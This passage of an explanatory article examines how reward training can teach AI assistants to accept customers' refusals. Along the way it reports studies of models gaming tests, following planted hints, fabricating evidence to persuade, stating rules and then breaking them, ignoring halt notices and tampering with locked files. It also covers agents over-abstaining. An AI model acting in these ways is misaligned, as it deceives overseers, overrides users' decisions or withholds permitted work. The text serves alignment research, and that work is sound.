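Part of this gap comes from the copies' different starting scores. The early copy started at about 0.76 and fell by roughly 0.16, while the late copy started at about 0.91 and fell by between 0.03 and 0.13. The late penalty lowered the score less, but the difference between the two drops is smaller than the difference between the final scores.

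In another of Xu's runs, the penalty had a weight of 1 from the first step, but the shortcut still formed, reaching 0.89 and then fading to 0.67 within 150 steps. So starting the penalty early did not reliably prevent the shortcut, and the shortcut could still weaken after it had formed. The late copy might have caught up if Xu had trained it for longer than 50 steps. Xu ran each penalised version only once, on one model, so chance may account for some of the differences.

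The direction of this result probably carries over to refusals, though the numbers may not, since an assistant that habitually persists produces few examples of stopping for training to reinforce. The model may be unable to follow the order of events in a video, but any assistant can write the one short sentence needed to accept a refusal. A late penalty might therefore work better on persistence than on visual shortcuts, provided that some sampled replies still stop. It is also unknown whether persistence appears as suddenly. An assistant may renew offers before reward training begins, just as Xu's model already scored 0.75 at the start, in which case even a penalty applied from the first step would come after the habit had formed.

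Dynalize adds a penalty only after a flaw has shown up in high-scoring replies, so its penalties always start a little late. Its reviews every five steps keep the delay short.

### Lessons in a different order

A developer might first teach an assistant to accept refusals and then reward it for completed sales, or do the reverse. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) simulated both orders with a very simple learner. In each situation, the learner either completes a task or follows a rule of conduct, which for a booking assistant could mean accepting a customer's refusal. In some situations people always reward following the rule, while an automated scorer always rewards completing the task.

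The learner counts which action earned the reward. After $n_H$ lessons from people who always reward the rule, followed by $n$ lessons from the scorer, its chance of breaking the rule is

$$\frac{1 + n}{2 + n_H + n}$$

After 100 lessons from people, the learner breaks the rule about 1% of the time, and 100 lessons from the scorer then raise that to half. But it is more likely than not to break the rule at least once within the first 12 lessons from the scorer. Even if it has had 1,000 lessons from people, that number rises only to 37. If 100 copies of that learner act at once, then by the same formula at least one is likely to break the rule within 4 lessons.

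The order of lessons doesn't affect where this learner ends up, because the formula uses only the totals. After a hundred lessons of each kind, it breaks the rule half the time, whichever kind came first. Order matters a great deal in a second version, where the learner forgets earlier lessons because each new one moves it a tenth of the way towards whatever earned the reward. Seven lessons from the scorer are then enough to make it break the rule more than half the time, however long people had taught it.

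Small neural networks showed the same contrast. Some trained only on the newest example, while others kept drawing on all their past examples, which is called replay. Networks that predicted which action would earn the reward first received about 139 lessons per situation from people. After 21 more lessons from the scorer, the network with replay broke the rules in 12% of cases. The network without replay broke them in more than 97% of cases after only three or four lessons from the scorer.

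Replay also preserved bad lessons. When training began with about 14 lessons per situation from the scorer, the network with replay still broke the rules about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of human feedback. The network without replay fell below that rate within about 30 rounds.

GRPO normally trains on fresh rollouts, so it looks more like the learner that forgets. If so, training on a sales reward last could quickly undo earlier lessons about refusals. But a language model has far more capacity than these networks, and nobody knows which learner it resembles. Brennan and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, an experiment that tests both orders on an open-weight language model, with and without replay. Their simulations also leave out a third option that matters for refusals, asking what the other person meant.

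Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested one of the two orders on a language model. They studied cheating and the model's own refusals, so their work bears only indirectly on refusals by users. They first taught gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, written rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They used documents about the rules, example answers and a reward from a judge. They then trained the model with rewards for breaking those rules.

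In one experiment, researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, models that had already learned the rules gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By 120 steps the two rates were about equal. When the researchers kept rewarding models for following the rules on some of the other prompts, the rate at 120 steps was 65%. Earlier training on the rules delayed the change, and continuing that training delayed it further. However, a model trained without the rule about harm changed about as slowly, so that rule did not cause the delay.

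In the other experiment, the reward came from coding tasks that the model could pass by cheating. Models with the rules still learned to cheat. Mixing in questions about the rules, which made up about a quarter of each training step, did not reduce the cheating. These questions were single exchanges, whereas the coding tasks took many steps. But on short text tasks unlike the coding ones, these models cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training.

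If refusals work the same way, an assistant that learned to accept them in short chats might keep accepting them there but learn to push past them in long bookings where only a sale is rewarded. Models with the rules justified 92% of their harmful answers by reasoning that the rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model. An assistant might similarly push past a refusal by concluding that "no insurance" doesn't cover luggage protection.

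The study used a single model and deliberately blunt rewards for misbehaviour. It did not test the opposite order, in which a model learns the rules after learning to break them.

### Penalties that a judge sometimes misses

A penalty also depends on a judge noticing the renewed offer. In the earlier example, the assistant stops at once if the penalty for each new rejection is more than 1.33, so a penalty of 1.5 is enough if the judge always applies it. If the judge misses one rejection in five, the average penalty falls to 1.2, and the best policy is to keep asking until the customer agrees.

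Judges also penalise replies that did nothing wrong. Suppose a judge is right with probability $a$, both when the assistant asked again and when it stopped. A penalty of size $c$ then separates the two by only

$$(2a - 1)\,c$$

on average. A judge that is right 90% of the time delivers 80% of the intended penalty, and one that is right 70% of the time delivers 40%. One that is right half the time charges both kinds of reply equally and teaches nothing.

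In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran the closest test on a language model. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which it could overwrite the tests instead of solving the problem. They penalised it based on labels that were 90%, 70% or 50% accurate, which they made by randomly flipping some correct labels. They ran each version ten times.

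More accurate labels led to less cheating, as expected from the average reward for cheating. With 90% accuracy, cheating earned about 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. Random labeling errors therefore seem to act much like a smaller penalty, and a developer could partly offset them by increasing the penalty.

That does not work when the mistakes follow a pattern. Real monitors in the same study did worse than randomly flipped labels of equal or lower accuracy, because the model could learn what the monitors tended to miss. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that penalising only the detectable form of a behaviour left a high rate of the undetected form. Neither study involved refusals, but a judge that always overlooks polite renewed offers would probably teach the assistant to make them politely, whereas missing a random fifth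 of renewed offers would weaken the penalty.

### Intermittent rewards and punishments in animals

Research on animals suggests that applying a penalty inconsistently could make a behaviour more persistent, as well as weakening the penalty. Animals that were rewarded only some of the time keep trying for longer after the rewards end than animals that were rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, where extinction means the fading of a behaviour that is no longer rewarded. The review *Avian Emotions* describes the effect as occurring in many species and under a wide range of conditions.

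*Affective–associative two-process theory* summarises one explanation, which is that an animal has to miss several expected rewards before it can tell that something has changed. An animal used to a reward every time notices at once. If one request in eight succeeds, as in the insurance example, ten in a row will fail by chance 26% of the time, and the probability doesn't drop below 5% until 23 in a row.

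Another explanation, the sequential theory mentioned in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, fits refusals more closely. According to this theory, animals learn that a run of failures tends to come before a reward. An assistant trained on customers who say no twice and then agree could learn to treat a no as an ordinary step toward a sale.

Even so, a language model doesn't lose a habit the way an animal does. If sales stop earning reward and nothing else affects the reward, GRPO makes no update, whether the earlier rewards were regular or not. The effect seen in animals seems more likely when the policy can respond to past outcomes, such as refusals and concessions earlier in the same conversation. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* cites an artificial learner that shows the effect, and that learner tracks the time since its last reward.

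Inconsistent punishment can have a similar result. *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* describes rats that found food at the end of a runway every time but received an electric shock on a random half of their runs. When the food stopped, they kept running longer than rats that had never been shocked.

By the arithmetic above, however, a penalty applied half the time is half as large on average, which is still better than none. If language models resembled the rats, an assistant penalised only occasionally, while its sales kept earning reward, could become harder to stop than one never penalised. No one seems to have tested this directly in language models, so the parallel is only a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by training three copies of an assistant, one with no penalty, one with a penalty on a random half of renewed offers, and one with a penalty on all of them. They could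 then penalise every renewed offer in all three and compare how many training steps each copy needs before it accepts refusals.

### Raising the penalty by attempt or over training

A penalty can rise within a conversation or over training, and the two are easy to confuse. A graded penalty rises within a conversation but can stay the same throughout training. If a developer raises a penalty over training, any renewed offer is penalized more heavily at step 300 than at step 30.

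In *Independent Heritability of Aversive Learning Influences on Cocaine-Seeking and Punishment Resistance*, rats pressed a lever for food. From the sixth trial of a session, they also received a shock, which grew stronger every three trials. In *Punishment-resistant alcohol intake is mediated by the nucleus accumbens shell*, rats received a shock with alcohol, and the shock grew stronger across sessions. With each increase, the rats took fewer shocks, even the rats that punishment deterred least.

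Another idea is that animals get used to punishment, so raising it gradually suppresses a behaviour less than starting at full strength. The alcohol result does not settle this, because it shows how the same rats responded to one level after another, not how they would have responded to the strongest shock on the first day.

With language models, a gradual increase could be worse for a simpler reason. Take the example where the assistant stops only when the penalty exceeds 1.33, and suppose a developer raises a flat penalty evenly from 0 to 2 over 300 steps. For the first 200 steps, asking again still earns more reward than stopping, so training strengthens the habit. That leaves 100 steps to undo it, which Xu's timing test suggests is harder than preventing it.

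The disadvantage could be smaller if the formula divides by the standard deviation, because even a small early penalty could then have its full effect in groups where only the penalty differs. Starting at full strength also carries a risk. In Reinforced Hesitation, a heavy penalty made the model abstain on nearly all easy puzzles for a time, and a gradual increase might spare an assistant that phase.

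## How persistence after a refusal is reduced

The easiest remedy is a clearer refusal, because it needs no training. Search agents gave up far more often once the tool's refusals included an explanation, and an explicit rule stopped two of Lim and Neo's three models from tampering with locked files. But a customer who writes "no thanks" shouldn't have to explain how to obey it, so developers also have to change the assistant.

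How well that works depends on what else they reward. In the second half of their prosecutor experiment, Wei and colleagues tried four remedies while still rewarding the prosecutor for changing a stubborn juror's mind. The prosecutor still always spoke three times per game, so we can only infer how often an assistant would ask again.

### Four remedies for a prosecutor

The remedies act at different points in training:

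- Guidance adds definitions of all 42 persuasion strategies, acceptable and misaligned, to the prompt.
- Clean demonstrations come before reward training. A model argued 200 cases, the researchers kept the 614 games in which a judge found no misaligned strategy, and the prosecutor learned to imitate them. It learned either from its own clean games or from those of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model.
- A penalty takes 0.3 off the reward for each kind of misaligned strategy that the judge finds in a game.
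- Detection training teaches the prosecutor to tell real evidence from invented evidence, alongside the usual reward for persuasion.

Guidance and demonstrations helped at first, as the first three rows show. The last two rows give the results after 200 steps of reward training with the penalty.

| Remedy | Steps of reward training | Misaligned strategies per game, Qwen3-4B | Misaligned strategies per game, Qwen3-8B |
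|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0 | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Guidance, own clean games | 0 | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | 0 | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Guidance and penalty | 200 | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's clean games and penalty | 200 | −72.1% | −60.5% |

The guided prosecutors soon went back to misaligned strategies when the researchers trained them for 100 steps on the juror's belief alone, without the penalty. Those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini still used fewer of these strategies than the base model did at the same stage. In some games, the prosecutor correctly listed the prohibited strategies in its private reasoning, then used them in its speech. An assistant could likewise state the rule about declined offers and still break it if breaking it earns more reward.

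The penalty's effect lasted because it changed what earned the reward, but it made the prosecutors less persuasive. With guidance and the penalty, the average shift in the juror's belief grew by 27% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Qwen3-8B. Training on belief alone, with the plain prompt, had increased it by about 76% and 132% in half as many steps. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's clean games restored some of the lost persuasiveness, with gains of 31% and 48.5%. The researchers judged this combination of guidance, demonstrations and penalties the best balance, comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 on the same task. Imitating its own clean games gave a prosecutor hardly any lasting advantage, perhaps because they contained no new arguments.

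Every prosecutor trained with the penalty also had guidance in its prompt, so the study didn't test the penalty alone. The penalty is 0.3 for each kind of misconduct. The stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9, so using three kinds cancels the largest possible gain. Using a single kind still increases the reward if it raises the final belief by more than 0.3.

The penalty also applies only once for each kind of misconduct, so a prosecutor that has invented one witness can invent five more without further penalty. The main measure would miss those extra witnesses too, because it counts kinds of misconduct per game.

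This may be partly why the penalty reduced coercive strategies much more than distortive ones such as false evidence. Coercion is also easier to spot, since a phrase like "I urge you to update your belief" is visible in the speech itself, whereas a judge has to check an invented fact against the case file. This is mildly encouraging for reducing persistence, because pressing someone who has said no is closer to coercion than to inventing evidence.

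The researchers trained prosecutors to detect fabrications using real evidence, paraphrases of it, copies with one detail changed, and claims that prosecutors had made up. The paraphrases and changed copies kept prosecutors from passing by judging length or style. After this training, the prosecutors spotted fabrications almost perfectly, yet used about as many misaligned strategies as those trained on the juror's belief alone. The penalty reduced misconduct without making prosecutors much better at spotting fabrications. Teaching an assistant to recognise a refusal may therefore do little to reduce persistence unless the assistant is also penalised for ignoring one.

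### Whether the behaviour comes back

Developers often train a model further after fixing a fault, and the fault can return. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well several fixes survive further training. They gave models one of two bad habits, removed the habit, and then trained the models again.

Both models had habits that don't involve refusals. One cheated on multiple-choice questions by following hints in the prompt. If the prompt claimed that a senior researcher had given E as the answer, for example, the model chose E even when it was wrong. The other had learned to write insecure code and, as a side effect, gave harmful replies to ordinary messages, such as suggesting expired medicine in reply to "Hey, I feel bored".

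The researchers compared several ways of removing the cheating. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate 1,000 correct answers to questions with misleading hints. GRPO sampled four answers to each question and gave a reward of +1 for the right answer and −1 for the planted one. Unlearning trained the model to make its old cheating answers less likely.

They also introduced a method of their own called PEARL, which adds practice at recovering from a bad start:

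1. Collect answers in which the original model cheats.
2. Cut each one off at a random point.
3. Have the current model continue from there, as well as from the plain question.
4. Score and train only the new part, comparing it with other continuations from the same point.

Ordinary GRPO gives a model little practice at recovering, because few of its rollouts go wrong once it mostly behaves. An assistant that usually accepts the first no therefore gets almost no training in what to do after it has already asked twice. With PEARL, a developer could start some rollouts after the second request, or in the middle of a sentence such as "Of course, no insurance, although most people". The hindsight examples that Guan and colleagues added for puzzles already contain the act of giving up, whereas PEARL leaves the model to work out how to recover.

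The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b cheated, first after each fix and then after imitating new examples of cheating. The percentages cover only questions that the model got right without a hint.

| Method | After the fix | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on corrected cheating answers | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% |
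| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

Before any fix, the cheating model followed the hint 70.3% of the time after a first round of training that also used 2,000 examples. All four fixes therefore left some resistance. The original gpt-oss-20b, which had not been trained to cheat, followed hints 26.1% of the time, and only the PEARL version stayed below that rate after retraining.

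Training on 6,000 harmless reasoning examples also brought back some of the cheating. The rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1% for supervised fine-tuning, from 6.6% to 12.4% for GRPO and from 2.0% to 4.1% for PEARL. A developer who trains a habit out of a model and then improves its mathematics should therefore test for the habit again.

Results on the smaller Qwen3-4B were more mixed. GRPO alone left it cheating 74.8% of the time and reduced its accuracy on ordinary questions to 25.1%, probably because too few rollouts contained proper answers for GRPO's comparison between rollouts to work. A short round of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO prevented this collapse and reduced cheating to 1.3%, but accuracy on ordinary questions was only 40.8%, compared with 49.7% for PEARL. After 2,000 new cheating examples, the model fixed by plain supervised fine-tuning cheated less than the PEARL version.

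The rate of bad behaviour isn't enough to judge a fix. Unlearning reduced Qwen3-4B's cheating to 0.6%, the lowest figure of all, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly. On gpt-oss-20b, unlearning left cheating at 44.7%.

No single cue set off the harmful replies, so the researchers used general safety examples. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the share of harmful replies from 29.5% to 3.83%. GRPO and PEARL, each applied after a short round of the same fine-tuning, reduced it to 3.15% and 1.02%. After training on 18,000 further examples of insecure code, the share was 14.82% with supervised fine-tuning, 6.28% with GRPO and under 2% with PEARL. Training on reasoning examples did not bring the harmful replies back.

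Some of PEARL's advantage comes from sampling more rollouts. When He and colleagues gave GRPO the same 24 rollouts per prompt and skipped the earlier fine-tuning for both, GRPO ended at 1.50% after the 18,000 examples and PEARL at 0.12%. The same judge model gave the reward and scored the results, but three other judges also found very few harmful replies from PEARL.

Ignoring a refusal probably falls somewhere between the two habits. A refusal is a cue in the conversation, like the hint, so a developer can write examples that target it. But people refuse in many ways, and an assistant may persist because it is pushy in general. Well-chosen examples would take little effort to try first, and PEARL would be most useful if the habit proves hard to specify.

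The durability tests also leave out the most worrying kind of later training. He and colleagues revived the habits by training models to imitate bad examples, but a booking assistant is more likely to be trained with a new reward for sales. The prosecutor experiment is closer to that case, and its demonstrations lost much of their effect within 100 steps. Applying a penalty early, before the habit spreads, may help, but the developer would still have to keep it in place for as long as sales earn a reward.

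### What OpenAI's rules ask for

These methods all need a definition of good behaviour. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, an assistant may politely push back on a request that seems to go against the user's interests, "while remaining respectful of the user's final decisions". OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version in 2024, listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours.

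The October rules also imply that a refusal lasts. A user's later message can replace an earlier instruction, but when it is unclear whether the subject has changed, the assistant should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters. "No insurance" would normally still apply ten messages later. However, OpenAI notes that ChatGPT shortens conversations that grow too long for the model, so a refusal could be cut.

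The ban on pursuing revenue or upselling covers only sales for OpenAI and other providers of language models. In OpenAI's example, a user who is short of money asks about a paid plan, and a good reply points out that the free one may be enough. But a rail company that builds a booking assistant on OpenAI's model counts as a developer, so its instructions outrank the user's, and it may tell the assistant to offer insurance. The passage on final decisions outranks the company's instructions, but it concerns requests that the assistant disagrees with and doesn't mention repeated offers.

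The rules for agents are stricter about actions than about words. The assistant must stay within the scope it has agreed with the user, even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope needs a time limit, and an agent that delegates work must make sure its helpers also obey requests to stop.

It is harder to decide how much authority a refusal from a tool should have. By default, tool output has no authority over the assistant, which protects users from instructions planted on web pages. But this default could also lead an agent to ignore a genuine halt notice at the end of a command's output. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 update clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, when this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

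These rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow them. The available measurements are mixed, and they are indirect because none of the tests counted renewed offers. GPT-5.1 usually obeyed Han's instruction not to suggest a next step. GPT-5.6 Terra obeyed the explicit rule about locked files but usually tried to get around the bare error. GPT-4o, whose agents ignored every halt notice, was released before these rules, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether the rules work.

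OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* again on 18 August 2026, and its summary of the changes doesn't mention users' final decisions. The company also adjusts this kind of behaviour without changing the *Model Spec*. In March 2026, for example, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasing follow-ups such as "If you want…". The announcement gives no figures, so it's unclear whether the model made fewer offers or only worded them differently.

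### A sample reward rule

A developer could turn a rule like OpenAI's into a reward for the booking assistant. The version below is an untested illustration. Each rollout begins just after the customer declines insurance, so training doesn't discourage the first offer or reward the assistant for making offers so that it can drop them.

| What the assistant does after the refusal | Reward |
|---|---|
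| Books the right train and makes no further attempt | +1, once, at the end |
| Asks one question about what the refusal covers | −0.2 |
| Books the train and sells a policy that meets a condition the customer has stated | +2, instead of the +1 |
| Makes any other further attempt, including a second question | −1 for the first, −2 for the second, −3 for the third and so on; no +1, and no reward for a sale |

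The permitted question is for refusals like "not that one", which could mean one policy or all insurance. It has a small price because a free question would always be worth asking. Suppose there is a chance $q$ that the customer answers with a condition the assistant can meet, and then buys. Asking is worth

$$2q + (1 - q) - 0.2 = 0.8 + q$$

and stopping is worth 1, so the assistant should ask only if $q$ is above 0.2. After "just the ticket", it should be well below that.

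Giving no reward for a sale made through pressure matters more than the exact penalties. Under the earlier rules, an assistant could still gain reward by pressing the customers most likely to give in, but under this one it loses reward by pressing even a customer who is certain to agree.

Four rollouts, none of which makes a sale, show how the rule would affect training. One stops, one asks the permitted question and then stops, one renews the offer once, and one renews it twice. Their rewards are 1, 0.8, −1 and −3, which gives advantages of +1.55, +1.35, −0.45 and −2.45 before any division by the standard deviation. If all four had renewed the offer once, the developer would need to add examples of stopping, or use rollouts that start further into the conversation.

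With a perfect judge, a flat penalty of 1 would work as well as the rising one. The rising penalty helps when the judge mistakes some renewed offers for permitted ones and rewards the resulting sales. Suppose the judge makes this mistake 60% of the time and each attempt has a 40% chance of success. An assistant that had already lost its +1 would then gain by continuing under the flat penalty but lose by continuing under the rising one. An assistant that hadn't yet broken the rule would gain by trying only if the judge let through more than about 80% of renewed offers.

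That margin assumes the judge's mistakes are random. The judge might consistently miss persistence that is phrased in a particular polite way, so developers should regularly read some of the conversations it approved.

### Giving up too early

An assistant can avoid every penalty for persistence by giving up whenever it meets resistance. Some of Zhang and colleagues' search agents learned to abstain on nearly every question because abstaining earned a small reward. The sample rule guards against this by rewarding a stop only when the assistant also books the right train, since the customer declined the insurance but still wants to travel.

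An assistant also fails if it drops an offer that the customer has left open. Suppose 10 in 100 customers who decline an insurance policy say "not for four pounds", and the company sells another for two pounds. An assistant that never mentions insurance again treats the other 90 correctly but fails these 10. The higher reward for meeting a stated condition encourages it to offer the cheaper policy, but only if the training conversations include such customers and the assistant makes that offer in some rollouts.

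Withholding a warning can do more damage. If the customer has also said "no more extras" and the assistant then sees that a strike has cancelled the last train home, it should tell them. The customer refused only to buy things, and they need this fact for the journey they are booking.

The sample rule could train an assistant to keep quiet about the strike. If the judge mistakes one warning in five for a renewed offer, a rollout with a warning earns 1 four times out of five and −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.6, while a rollout that says nothing always earns 1. For needed warnings to earn more on average than silence, the developer would have to add more than 0.5 to the reward for each one the judge recognises.

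Rewarding warnings creates a new loophole, because an assistant can present an offer as a warning. In the Leeds conversation, the assistant mentioned that the line often ran late, then offered insurance again. A reasonable test is whether the message would still be useful without the offer. News of the strike passes this test, so the assistant should give it once, without a sales pitch, and leave the decision to the customer. A fixed penalty for each further attempt is unsuitable where someone's life may be at risk, as with the suicidal users in Nepal and colleagues' study, and a developer would need separate rules for those cases.

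An agent that meets an obstacle can report it instead of giving up or pressing on. Under OpenAI's rules, an agent that can't finish a task within the agreed scope should tell the user and ask for approval to go further. A coding agent that finds a locked file could explain that the task requires changing it and ask whether to unlock it. If the user says no, the agent should leave the file locked and finish whatever it can without changing it.
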